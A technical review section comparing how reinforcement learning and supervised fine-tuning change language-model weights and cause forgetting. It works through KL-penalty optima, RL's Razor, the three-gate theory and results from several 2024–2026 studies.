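The UniReason models and the distillation comparison in *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* come close to parts of this design. But the distillation runs differed in learning rate and length, and the UniReason runs may have too.

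If SFT and RL had the same sparsity once these settings matched, the original contrast would mostly reflect how developers usually run the two methods. If RL still left more weights unchanged, gradient size would be an unlikely explanation, because Adam largely removes differences in scale. More likely, RL's gradients would be changing direction more often. SFT repeatedly pushes the model towards the same fixed texts, while RL's answers and rewards vary between batches, so more of RL's updates may cancel out.

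## How do KL regularisation and the training objective confine the change?

Even at similar learning rates, RL might leave more weights unchanged than SFT because the KL penalty discourages large changes in the model's outputs. Another possible reason is that RL trains on answers the model already gives, while SFT can push it towards text it would almost never write. The published evidence favours the second explanation, though the supporting proofs establish less than some of the papers claim.

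### The best distribution under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y, π_ref(y) the reference model's probability, and r(y) the reward. RL with a KL penalty maximises

E[r] − β · KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) · [ r(y) − β · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

Lambert derives the solution by dividing this expression by −β, which turns it into a quantity to minimise:

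Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / ( π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ) )

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the terms π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) don't add up to 1. Dividing them by their sum, Z, gives a proper distribution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The quantity to minimise is now KL(π‖π*) − log Z. Z doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when the two distributions are identical, so the best π is π*.

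Suppose a base model gives answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. B and C are correct and earn a reward of 1, while A earns 0. The best distribution depends on β:

| β | A (wrong) | B (correct) | C (correct) | KL from base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.00005 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.69 |

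B remains 1.5 times as likely as C at every β because the two have the same reward. Without a penalty, any split of the probability between B and C earns the full reward, but even a tiny penalty makes 60/40 the single best split.

The formula also keeps very unlikely answers rare. Suppose a prompt's only correct answer has a reference probability of one in a billion. At a β of 0.1, the best distribution makes that answer about 22,000 times as likely, which is still only about 1 in 45,000. This helps if a faulty reward favours an answer the model shouldn't produce, such as harmful text, but it is a handicap if the answer requires a skill the model needs to learn.

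### Why the penalty doesn't make updates sparse

The optimum of the KL-regularised objective specifies the model's outputs, which many different sets of weights could produce. To affect sparsity, the KL penalty would have to act on individual weights during training, and it does so only weakly.

It has no effect at all on the first step if training starts from the reference model. The gradient of the KL divergence is

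Σ ∇π(y) · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) + Σ ∇π(y)

At the start of training, the model is identical to the reference model, and the gradient of the KL penalty is zero. One term of that gradient is weighted by the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, which is zero when the models are identical. The other term is the gradient of the sum of the probabilities, which is zero because they always add up to 1. The first step is therefore the same whether the penalty's coefficient, β, is 0.001 or 100. Clipping based on changes in token probabilities can't affect that step either, because no probability has changed yet.

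As the model moves away, the penalty grows roughly with the square of the change, in line with the Fisher approximation. Consider one weight that moves by Δ, where g is the gradient of the reward and F is the sensitivity of the outputs to that weight. The objective is approximately

g · Δ − ½ · β · F · Δ²

and the best change is Δ = g / (βF). With g = 0.01, β = 0.1 and F = 1, the weight moves by 0.1. Raising β to 1 reduces the movement to 0.01, but no finite β reduces it to zero.

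An L1 penalty instead subtracts λ · |Δ|, so even the smallest movement is penalised at a rate of λ per unit. If λ is 0.02 and the reward gradient is 0.01, any movement adds more penalty than reward, and the best change is exactly zero. This is why statisticians use L1 penalties when they want sparse solutions. The KL penalty is almost zero for small changes, and it constrains insensitive weights least. With the same reward gradient, a weight with one hundredth of the sensitivity would move 100 times as far.

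A strong KL penalty could still raise the measured sparsity indirectly, by making some weight changes so small that BF16 rounding erases them. But the penalty applies only to the prompts used in RL. Lambert describes how the developers of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that followed instructions, added ordinary pretraining text to the RL objective to reverse drops in performance on public language benchmarks. Staying close to the starting model on the RL prompts was therefore not enough to protect all its other abilities.

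### How SFT and RL push on the same answer

If SFT uses answer k as its target, a gradient step changes the logit (the raw score) of each answer j in proportion to

1(j = k) − π(j)

where 1(j = k) is 1 for the target and 0 for every other answer. In the example, SFT on C pushes the three logits by −0.5, −0.3 and +0.8. The push on the target equals one minus its probability, so it is strongest when the model finds the target least likely. An answer with a probability of one in a million gets a push of almost 1.

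A policy gradient, the basic update in most RL methods, uses the same expression but multiplies it by the advantage of an answer that the model has sampled. Averaged over many samples, the push on answer j is

π(j) · [ A(j) − average advantage ]

The model's own probability now multiplies the push. With a large group of samples, GRPO gives A an advantage of −1, and B and C an advantage of +1, because the mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Here are the average pushes:

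| Training | A (wrong) | B (correct) | C (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on C | −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.8 |
| GRPO | −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| SFT on the model's own correct answers | −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.2 |

All three methods push equally hard against the wrong answer, but SFT on C also lowers B, a correct answer the model already preferred. SFT on the model's own correct answers gives the same average push as GRPO, because 60% of those answers are B and 40% are C. The difference between SFT and RL here comes from the source of the answers, not the loss function.

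Shenfeld and colleagues found the same thing when they trained a model on science questions in four ways. GRPO used the model's own right and wrong answers, while 1–0 Reinforce, a simpler method, used only the right ones. SFT used right answers from another model, and SimPO used pairs of right and wrong answers from other models. The two methods that used the model's own answers reached a given accuracy with a much smaller KL divergence from the base model. Whether a method also used wrong answers made little difference. This makes sense in the three-answer example, where ignoring wrong answers halves GRPO's average push on every logit but leaves its direction unchanged.

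Lambert presents another explanation, from *Retaining by Doing* (2025), based on the order of the KL divergence. SFT minimises KL(target‖π), where the target is the distribution of the training texts, while RL with a penalty minimises KL(π‖π*). In SFT, the loss is high wherever the target has probability and the model has little, so the model has to spread its probability over all the training texts. With the RL order, a model that already has several separate kinds of behaviour can shift one of them towards high reward without changing the others.

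This may describe what happens partway through training, but the order can't be the whole explanation. If a model can match its target exactly, both divergences reach zero at the same distribution. SFT on a 60/40 mixture of B and C would then reach the same distribution as RL with a very small penalty. SFT on human or teacher text ends up elsewhere mainly because it has a different target.

### The theory behind RL's Razor

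Shenfeld and colleagues used no KL penalty in their language-model runs, so something else must have kept the models close to their starting points. Their theory, which they call RL's Razor, is that on-policy RL is biased towards the solutions to a new task that are closest to the base model in KL divergence.

The theory starts with what happens when a model keeps only its correct answers. Let S be the set of correct answers and p(S) their total probability under the base model p. For any new distribution q that gives only correct answers,

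KL(q‖p) = KL( q ‖ p given S ) − log p(S)

The last term is the same for every perfect solution. The other is zero only if q keeps the base model's relative preferences among the correct answers. In the example:

| Perfect solution | A, B, C | KL(new‖base) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the base model's correct answers | 0, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.69 |
| SFT on B alone | 0, 1, 0 | 1.20 |
| SFT on C alone | 0, 0, 1 | 1.61 |

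All three solutions are always correct, but SFT on C alone moves the model more than twice as far as necessary by this measure.

Shenfeld and colleagues then treat policy-gradient training as a loop. The current model generates answers, training discards the wrong ones and fits the model to the rest, and the loop repeats. They prove that this process converges to the closest perfect solution that the model can represent, under several conditions:

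- Every answer is simply right or wrong, and the number of possible answers is finite.
- The distributions that the model can represent form an exponential family, a mathematically convenient class to which neural networks do not in general belong, as the paper acknowledges.
- At least one of those distributions solves the task perfectly.
- Each round fits the correct answers exactly, or with errors that add up to a finite total.

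Requiring an exact fit is far from normal practice, in which each gradient step moves the model only slightly towards the correct answers. In the example, the average push is 0.3 on B and 0.2 on C, so B's lead over C grows with every step. If training adjusts the three logits directly and follows the average gradient in very small steps, the model reaches 99% accuracy with about 82% of its probability on B and 17% on C, at a KL divergence of 0.76. The closest solution with that accuracy has 59% on B and 40% on C, at the minimum divergence of 0.64. If training continues indefinitely, almost all the probability moves to B, and the divergence approaches 1.20.

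Gradient steps therefore favour answers the base model found likely, as the theory says, but they don't necessarily find the closest solution. The allowance for errors also seems too generous. If the first round mistakenly leaves the model choosing B over C by 81 to 19, later rounds preserve the mistake even when they are fitted exactly, because B and C earn the same reward.

The theorem also puts the new model first in the KL divergence, while the rule that Shenfeld and colleagues use to predict forgetting puts the base model first. In the base-first order, all three perfect solutions above have an infinite divergence, because the base model often gives A and the new model never does. Real models keep a little probability on every answer, so the model that has moved further when measured in one order has often moved further in the other too. But the theorem doesn't explain why the base-first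 order should predict forgetting.

### Removing the penalty and changing the data

Mukherjee and colleagues tested the KL penalty by training a 7-billion-weight Qwen chat model with a variant of GRPO. The run with the penalty left 69.8% of the weights unchanged, and the run without it left 68.8% unchanged. They don't report the penalty's strength, β, for this pair, so a much stronger penalty might have a larger effect. However, other training without a KL penalty also produced sparse updates. SimPO, whose loss contains no reference model, left between 76% and 91% of the weights unchanged in four models. Zhu and colleagues' RL run on an 8-billion-weight Qwen model, which used no KL penalty, left 79.7% unchanged.

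Mukherjee and colleagues reach the same conclusion about gradient clipping, which scales a whole gradient down when its norm is too large, but they give no separate figure for it. One would expect a small effect, because Adam would take nearly the same steps if clipping halved every gradient throughout a run. Clipping on token probabilities is a different technique, and the experiment provides little evidence about its effect.

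Changing the data had a far larger effect. Mukherjee and colleagues call data "in-distribution" if it resembles what the model would write itself. They produced such data for SFT by rejection sampling, generating answers with the model and keeping only the correct ones.

| Loss | Training data | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | The model's own correct answers | 91.2% |
| SFT, repeated with new answers (RAFT++) | The model's own correct answers | 69.4% |
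| SFT (Tulu 3 8B) | Out-of-distribution text | 6.8% |
| DPO (Tulu 3 8B) | Similar to the earlier SFT data | 81.4% |
| DPO (Zephyr 7B) | Out-of-distribution answers | 7.7% |

(The paper's text gives 6.8% for Zephyr.)

The same loss can evidently produce either a sparse or a dense update. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that training on text the model already assigns high probability requires little change to the weights. But smaller gradients alone probably don't explain this, since Adam mostly normalises their size.

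The direction of the gradients may matter more. If a model trains on its own answers without filtering, the average gradient on every logit is zero, because each answer appears as often as the model already predicts. Keeping only correct answers adds a consistent gradient, but it shrinks as the model improves. Much of the remaining gradient is sampling noise, which tends to cancel between batches, whereas a fixed set of unfamiliar texts repeatedly pushes the model in the same direction.

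The comparison in the table doesn't prove that explanation, because the runs used different models and, in several cases, came from different developers. Learning rate and training length may account for part of the gap. Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that they varied one factor at a time and sometimes had to use public models, so combinations of factors might also matter.

### The three-gate theory

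Zhu and colleagues accept that RL often works without an explicit penalty, but they argue that on-policy training imposes an implicit one. Their three-gate theory describes how this might produce the pattern of changes they observed:

1. The "KL anchor" limits how far each RL step can change the model's outputs, and therefore its weights.
2. "Model geometry" steers the limited change away from the principal directions of the weight matrices.
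3. "Precision" hides the smallest changes, because BF16 rounds them away.

For the KL anchor, they define a target distribution proportional to π(y) · exp(r(y)/β), where π is now the current model. They prove that if a sufficiently small step fits the model to this target as well as possible, the KL divergence between the new and old models can't be much larger than the divergence between the target and the old model. They then convert the limit on outputs into a limit on weights. If one step has a KL divergence of at most K, and the outputs have a sensitivity of at least μ in every direction the update uses, then approximately

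‖Δθ‖ ≤ √(2K/μ)

The argument for the geometry gate uses two standard results about matrices. Adding ΔW to a matrix changes each singular value by at most the largest singular value of ΔW. It also rotates the group of k leading directions by an angle whose sine is at most the largest singular value of ΔW divided by the gap between the original matrix's kth singular value and the next. If the gap is 0.5 and the largest singular value of ΔW is 0.05, the rotation is less than 6 degrees.

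These results are correct under their restrictive assumptions, but they cover only a single small step, while one of Zhu and colleagues' training setups made 1,280 updates. Suppose each update had a KL divergence of 0.000001. If the updates all pointed the same way, the quadratic formula would give a total of about 1.6, and the model would be heavily changed. If they pointed in unrelated directions, the total would be about 0.0013, and the model would be nearly unchanged. Both outcomes are consistent with the theorem.

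The limit on the weights also depends heavily on μ. With K = 0.0001, the limit is 0.014 if μ is 1, and 14 if μ is one in a million. Some directions have no effect on the outputs, as when one matrix doubles and the next one halves to compensate. The proposition assumes that the update doesn't move the weights in these directions.

For RL without a KL penalty, Zhu and colleagues rely on clipping to limit the change. Their proof assumes that clipping keeps the probability of every sampled token within a fixed band, but training on other tokens can still move a clipped token's probability outside it. Even if the assumption holds, the general bound is loose, allowing a KL divergence of 223 for a 1,000-token answer with a band of 20% on either side. The paper also gives a tighter bound for small steps, and in its own run without a penalty, the divergence rose steadily but remained limited.

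The matrix results apply to any small update, including one from SFT. RL's target reweights answers the model already gives, so it is usually closer to the starting model than SFT's target is. That is a good reason to expect smaller steps, but it doesn't determine their direction, because a tiny update entirely along the principal directions would satisfy every inequality in the proof.

The evidence that RL avoids principal directions comes from experiments, where rounding could explain some of the pattern. The proofs don't show it, although the paper's title says that RLVR "provably learns off the principals". Zhu and colleagues used principal weights as a substitute for the curvature of the loss, which would take too much computation to measure in large reasoning models. They cited earlier evidence that disturbing these weights damages reasoning.

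The Fisher measurements by Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng also make it harder to accept that RL generally takes the path of lowest curvature. RL's largest gradients fell disproportionately on the weights where the KL divergence curves most steeply. Adam's rescaling could reduce this concentration, so the two sets of results aren't strictly contradictory.

### Small changes throughout the model

We might expect a weak penalty on every change to produce many small changes and no large ones. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) found this pattern after using DPO to make GPT-2 medium, an older OpenAI model, less toxic. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, an automated toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 21.7 to 23.3.

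Every part of the model had barely changed, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 between old and new parameters and an average difference in norm below 0.00001. The vectors that promote toxic words were still there, but the model activated them less. Lee and colleagues describe the change as an "offset" distributed across the layers, which steers the activations away from the regions that trigger those vectors.

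The KL constraint built into DPO might explain why the change is spread across many weights, and the quadratic form of the penalty offers some support for this. Suppose that ten weights could each produce the desired change, and that each has its own side effect on other outputs. Sharing the change equally makes every side effect a tenth as large. Because the penalty squares the side effects, each one adds a hundredth as much, and the total penalty is 90% lower than if one weight made the whole change. If the ten weights instead have identical effects on all outputs, the KL divergence is the same however the change is divided, so the penalty doesn't favour spreading it.

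Even without a KL penalty, gradient descent would spread the change across the weights, because every weight with a non-zero gradient moves at each step, and Adam makes those movements more equal in size. Lee and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with the KL explanation but doesn't establish it. A more direct test would be to repeat the training at several values of β while keeping the reduction in toxicity the same.

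### The text on which training acts

*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (Nie, 2026) argues that discussions of penalties and loss functions neglect a more basic factor, the states a model trains on. A state is the prompt plus everything written so far, from which the model predicts the next token. SFT uses states from a fixed dataset, while RL and on-policy distillation use states the model reaches itself. In Nie's account, training on the model's own states keeps changes local to situations it encounters, and KL penalties and clipping are additional constraints.

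The account predicts that a student can outperform a bad teacher. A teacher may perform badly because it reaches unpromising states, even if its next-token predictions from good states are useful. In on-policy distillation, the student's own outputs determine the states, and the teacher supplies only the predictions.

Nie tested this by training a 0.6-billion-weight Qwen model with LoRA on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Nie measured what the model retained using TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, and part of MMLU, a broad knowledge test. Nie designed the harsh SFT run to cause damage, with a high learning rate and five passes through the data.

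| Model | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44.8% | 30.0% | 43.6% |
| Mild SFT | 51.2% | 29.5% | 44.4% |
| Harsh SFT | 42.0% | 24.5% | 36.4% |
| On-policy distillation from the mild SFT model | 51.2% | 29.0% | 43.4% |
| On-policy distillation from the harsh SFT model | 46.6% | 27.5% | 43.0% |
| RL | 47.2% | 29.0% | 44.2% |

The student of the harsh SFT model beat its teacher on all three tests. On TruthfulQA and MMLU, however, it scored between the base model and the teacher, as one would expect if it had simply moved part of the way towards the teacher. Its score on GSM8K, the maths test, is higher than both, but only 1.8 points above the base model's. All the GSM8K scores are multiples of 0.2%, which would fit a test of 500 questions, so the gain may be just nine answers.

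Mild SFT counts against any strong version of the account, because it trained on fixed states yet improved maths more than RL did, with no overall loss on the other tests. On-policy distillation from the mild SFT model gave the same maths score and retained slightly less. On-policy states didn't guarantee a good result either. When the teacher supplied only its next-token probabilities, the student's maths score collapsed to 4.0%. In the successful versions, the teacher wrote short continuations instead. Learning rate and training length seem to matter at least as much as the source of the states in this experiment.

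Nie also compared the trained models' text with the base model's, using a distance based on simple word features. The distance was almost the same for the harsh SFT model, its student and the RL model, despite their different losses on the other tests. Nie concludes that the amount of drift can't by itself explain forgetting. The measure is crude, though, and two models could use similar words but differ greatly in whether their answers are right. Nie didn't measure changes in the weights, so the study doesn't show that on-policy states make updates sparse.

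On-policy distillation could help separate the effect of the states from the effect of RL's probability weighting. With a KL(teacher ‖ student) loss, the push on each token's logit is the teacher's probability minus the student's. A token to which the student assigns almost no probability can then get a strong push, as in SFT, even though the student generated the state. With a KL(student ‖ teacher) loss, the student's probability multiplies the push, as in RL. If the teacher and learning rate are the same, similar sparsity under both losses would suggest that the states matter most, while a much denser update under KL(teacher ‖ student) would point to the weighting.

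## Does changing few weights explain why some fine-tuned models forget less?

RL usually changes fewer weights than SFT, shifts the model's outputs less, and trains on text the model has just written. Any of these could be why it often forgets less. Because they tend to occur together, simply comparing RL with SFT can't separate them, but the explanations make different predictions:

- If leaving weights unchanged protects old abilities, a dense update should forget more than a sparse one, even when both teach the same task and shift the outputs equally.
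- If a small output shift protects them, forgetting should follow the KL divergence from the base model whatever the method, and SFT on well-chosen targets should do as well as RL.
- If on-policy data protects them, SFT on fixed texts should forget more than RL even when the texts resemble the model's own, and replacing them with fresh answers during training should help.

Output shift and on-policy data could both affect forgetting, since training on a model's own text tends to keep its outputs near the base model's. The two explanations lead to different predictions when SFT on fixed texts barely shifts the outputs, or when RL shifts them a lot.

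### Forgetting at equal accuracy on the new task

A model that learns less usually forgets less, so a fair comparison needs models that have learned the new task equally well. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with SFT and RL, varying the learning rate, batch size and other settings. They plotted each model's score on the new task against its average score on unrelated tests, then compared the best trade-offs each method achieved.

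In the language experiments, a Qwen model with 3 billion weights learned maths, chemistry or how to use software tools. For SFT, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the maths answers and GPT-4o wrote the chemistry answers. The tests of forgetting covered common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, instruction following and programming. In a robotics experiment, a model with 7 billion weights learned to pick up a can with a simulated arm, and the test of forgetting was opening and closing drawers.

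As the RL models improved on the new task, their scores on the old tests hardly changed. The SFT models lost old abilities, most sharply in maths, where even small gains came with large losses. In chemistry and tool use, they kept more of these abilities at first but lost them quickly as they neared high accuracy on the new task. Larger Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion weights started from higher scores but showed the same trade-off when trained on chemistry with SFT.

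The language experiments used overlapping learning rates, 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ for RL and 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 9 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT, so the result doesn't depend on the 40-fold differences that complicate comparisons between released models. But the result fits all three explanations, so Shenfeld and colleagues built a much smaller experiment to test the causes separately.

### The ParityMNIST experiments

In ParityMNIST, the task is to label a picture of a handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct for a picture of a 4. A three-layer network first learned both this task and how to recognise items of clothing, from 500 pictures of digits and 500 of clothing. Fine-tuning then used only the digits, and the drop in accuracy on clothing measured forgetting.

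The task has many perfect solutions, some much further from the starting network than others. In the first stage of training, the label for each digit was a random digit of the right parity, so the starting network should spread its probability roughly equally over the five correct answers. The KL divergence from the fine-tuned network to the starting network, KL(fine-tuned ‖ starting), is then about ln 5, or 1.61, if the fine-tuned network learns to answer 0 for every even digit. It is about ln 2.5, or 0.92, if the network picks equally between 0 and 4, and near zero if it keeps the original spread. Shenfeld and colleagues trained one set of SFT networks on the single-answer labels and another on the two-answer labels, while RL rewarded any correct digit.

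The researchers collected about 500 results per method, including checkpoints partway through training. When they plotted forgetting against the KL divergence on the digit task, the results for RL and both kinds of SFT fell on one curve. A quadratic fit accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). A quadratic fit for the language models had an R² of 0.71, and the paper doesn't report one for the robot.

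They also tried other predictors of forgetting in ParityMNIST:

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, base model first | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, fine-tuned model first | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance between outputs | 0.80 |
| Weights, Fisher-weighted L2 norm | 0.58 |
| Weights, largest singular value of the update | 0.58 |
| Activations, L2 distance | 0.55 |
| Weights, sum of absolute changes | 0.34 |

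Some networks did not forget after large weight changes, while others forgot after small ones. The poor result for the Fisher-weighted norm is surprising, because Shenfeld and colleagues computed the Fisher matrix on the old task, where the norm should approximate the output shift directly according to the quadratic formula. Many of the updates were probably too large for the approximation to hold. Shenfeld and colleagues claim that no rival came near the base-first version of the KL divergence, but reversing the order only lowered the score from 0.96 to 0.93.

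There is no R² for sparsity because the weight updates stopped being sparse when training used FP32, with no effect on performance. The case against sparsity as an explanation for reduced forgetting is therefore based on that comparison of number formats, not on evidence that sparsity predicts forgetting poorly.

Two more direct tests supported the KL explanation. For each picture, Shenfeld and colleagues computed the always-correct answer distribution closest to the base network's, which keeps the base network's relative preferences among the correct digits. Networks trained with SFT on labels drawn from this distribution forgot even less than those trained with RL. They also trained networks with SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network, and these matched the RL-trained network on both tasks to within noise. Neither result required on-policy data, so in this setting forgetting depended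 on the answer distribution the network ended up with, not on the training method that produced it.

However, the ideal labels made the task easy because they closely resemble the random labels from the first stage. SFT had little to change beyond making the network more accurate. Teaching a language model a new skill usually requires training it on answers it would rarely give at first.

### A correlation of 0.52

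In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found a much weaker relationship between KL and forgetting. They trained Llama and Qwen chat models with 1 to 8 billion weights on instruction following, general knowledge (the MMLU test) or Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. They measured forgetting as the average drop in accuracy across the tasks a model wasn't trained on, a set of maths problems and two safety datasets. A Llama model with 70 billion weights wrote the answers used for SFT.

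The figures below are percentage points, and a negative loss means that the other tasks improved.

| Model | Trained on | SFT: gain / loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain / loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Instructions | 24.2 / 5.6 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
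| Qwen 2.5 7B | MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

Models trained with GRPO forgot less than those trained with SFT in every case, including the three in which they also learned more. The paper lists a single learning rate for each model, so larger SFT steps don't seem to explain the gap. Lowering the learning rate reduced forgetting in SFT, but the model didn't reach the same accuracy on the new task, even after ten passes through the data.

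To test the KL explanation, Chen and colleagues estimated each model's divergence from its starting point on 100 examples. The divergence had a correlation of 0.52 with the loss on other tasks, which means a straight line accounts for 27% of the variation (0.52 squared). The curve that Shenfeld and colleagues fitted to their language models accounts for 71%. The gap is large, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because a curve can always fit at least as well as a line.

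Much of the weakness in the correlation between KL and forgetting comes from pooling different tasks. The paper lists KL and loss for 18 runs with its two smallest models, and these runs alone give the correlation of 0.52. KL reaches 1,255 on Countdown, while no run on another task exceeds 61. GRPO on Countdown gave the small Llama model a KL of 70.6 without any loss elsewhere, whereas a Qwen model trained on MMLU lost 14 points with a KL of only 3.0. Within a single task, the correlation is much higher, at 0.75 for instructions and 0.90 for both MMLU and Countdown. KL may therefore predict forgetting well among models that learned the same task but poorly across tasks.

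Even within a task, most of the relationship between KL and forgetting comes from the gap between GRPO and SFT. The 18 runs include two kinds of SFT, one on the large Llama model's answers and one on the fine-tuned model's own answers, which can be compared in six pairs. In four pairs, the run with the larger KL forgot less. KL therefore distinguishes GRPO from SFT but doesn't reliably rank the SFT runs. Some of those four results may be due to chance, because each pair has only one run of each kind and the estimate of KL is noisy.

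### Training on the model's own answers

Chen and colleagues use the name Self-SFT for SFT on the model's own answers. The starting model wrote five answers to each prompt, and they trained it on the correct ones. In theory, this provides a low-KL target, as the ideal labels do in ParityMNIST. If a low-KL target were enough to limit forgetting, Self-SFT should cause little of it.

Self-SFT caused heavy forgetting. After training on MMLU, the Llama model with 1 billion weights lost 34.6 points on the other tasks with Self-SFT, compared with 0.3 with GRPO. Its KL was also higher with Self-SFT, at 39.3 compared with 4.1. This is probably because the model trained repeatedly on a few fixed answers to each prompt and came to favour them over its other correct answers. The result is consistent with the link between KL and forgetting, but it shows that training towards a target close to the base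 model doesn't guarantee that the final model will stay close to the base model.

SFT worked much better when the model wrote a new set of answers at the start of each pass through the data. Chen and colleagues tried this on instruction following and MMLU, using Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion weights. These models were at least as accurate as those trained on the large model's answers, with mild forgetting or none. SFT on answers saved from a GRPO run also caused only slightly more forgetting than GRPO itself, similar to the result for the RL-taught networks in ParityMNIST.

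They also removed other parts of GRPO to test whether those parts were preventing forgetting. Without the KL penalty, the balance between learning and forgetting was similar except in the instruction-tuned Llama models. Models trained with REINFORCE, an older RL method that doesn't compare answers within a group, also forgot little. But the larger Llama model gained only 7.5 points on Countdown with REINFORCE, compared with 60.4 with GRPO, so the low forgetting may partly reflect less learning.

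There is therefore good evidence that on-policy data reduces forgetting, provided that "on-policy" means answers from roughly the current model. The paper gives no KL values for the runs with refreshed answers, so we can't rule out that they may help by limiting how much the model's outputs shift.

Self-SFT would also be evidence against the sparsity explanation if it changed few weights, because it caused a lot of forgetting. Chen and colleagues didn't count the changed weights. Mukherjee and colleagues got a very sparse update from similar training, but Chen and colleagues' learning rate of 10⁻⁴ for the smaller models makes an update that sparse unlikely.

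### Reasoning and general knowledge

Training a model to reason through maths problems doesn't affect all its other abilities equally. Rajani, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, trained OLMo 2, an open chat model with 7 billion weights, on school-level maths problems. GRPO used the model's own answers, while SFT used answers by DeepSeek-R1. These are the scores, in percent:

| Test | Before | GRPO | SFT, 1 pass | SFT, 3 passes |
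|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 35 | 40 | 32 | 42 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 80 | 78 | 73 | 56 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 62 | 59 | 57 | 58 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder knowledge) | 18 | 17 | 19 | 18 |
| IFEval (instruction following) | 68 | 47 | 22 | 33 |

The fairest comparison is between GRPO and three passes of SFT, because they scored similarly on harder maths. GRPO kept far more of the model's ability on GSM8K and in following instructions, but the two were only one point apart on each knowledge test. This experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that RL is especially good at preserving knowledge. GRPO still caused some forgetting, as the model's instruction-following score fell by 21 points.

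Rajani and colleagues suspect that the GSM8K score dropped because SFT damaged the model's ability to use worked examples in the prompt, rather than its arithmetic. The original model did well on this test only when the prompt included such examples, and the SFT text had none.

The shift in the model's outputs on held-out maths problems rose early under SFT and levelled off well above GRPO's. SFT also changed the weights more, especially in the middle feed-forward layers, which earlier research links to factual recall. Both differences are hard to interpret because SFT used a learning rate 50 times as high. Rajani and colleagues tried higher rates with GRPO, but training became unstable and the models did worse than the original. They also froze the feed-forward layers, which should have protected knowledge if changes there caused the damage. The results were inconclusive because scores were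 better on a graduate-level science test but worse on other tests.

Another study of SFT on reasoning traces, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models*, reports improved reasoning but severe losses in general performance. It compares the internal features of the original and fine-tuned models, and finds that SFT repurposes features the two models share and suppresses others found only in the original. The model didn't learn to reason when the researchers blocked gradients to the shared features, but it did when they blocked gradients to those found only in the original. The suppression therefore seems to be an unnecessary side effect of learning to reason, though this result doesn't show that preventing it would restore the lost general performance.

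The losses from SFT can be severe but narrow. Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, fine-tuned all the weights of a Qwen model and a Llama model on seven tasks each, then gave each of the 14 fine-tuned models nine other tests. All but one of the 14 lost at least 3 points on at least one test. Across the 126 results, 30 scores fell by at least 3 points, 55 rose by at least 3 points, and 41 changed by less than that. The paper calls the 30 losses "collapses", but the word suits only a few of them, since only 4 were 20 points or more.

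In the worst case, the Qwen model's score on GSM8K fell from 93.0% to 1.1% after training on medical questions. But when Abro and Tahir removed the weaker singular directions from the weight update, without any retraining, the model regained about 88% of what it had lost. Most of its maths ability was evidently still in the weights. This fits Palit and colleagues' finding that apparent forgetting can be a reversible loss of access.

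The experiment included no RL models, so it can't show that RL would have avoided the damage. But it does show that gains on some tests can hide a severe drop on another when the scores are averaged.

### When reinforcement learning forgets too

Two studies from 2026 challenge the idea that RL reliably resists forgetting. Luo, Wang and colleagues argue in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) that earlier experiments understated forgetting because they used old or narrow tasks, some of which the models had probably seen in pretraining. They trained a 4-billion-weight Qwen model that handles images and text on five recent tasks in sequence: medical questions, navigation, maths, puzzles and financial charts.

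The table gives the average accuracy on each task right after the model learned it, the average on all five tasks at the end of training, and the average on 11 outside tests. Dr. GRPO and GSPO are variants of GRPO. The model scored 59.5% on the outside tests before training.

| Method | Just after learning | At the end | Outside tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8% | 40.3% | 44.9% |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% | 53.1% |
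| Dr. GRPO | 55.3% | 44.7% | 51.8% |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% | 50.9% |

Models trained with each of the three RL methods forgot substantially, though less on average than those trained with SFT. On some tests, however, they forgot more than the SFT models. Accuracy on questions about real-world photographs fell from 68.2% to 51.2% with SFT and to 47.6% with GRPO. On a counting test, it fell from 82.9% to 66.8% with SFT and to 53.2% with Dr. GRPO.

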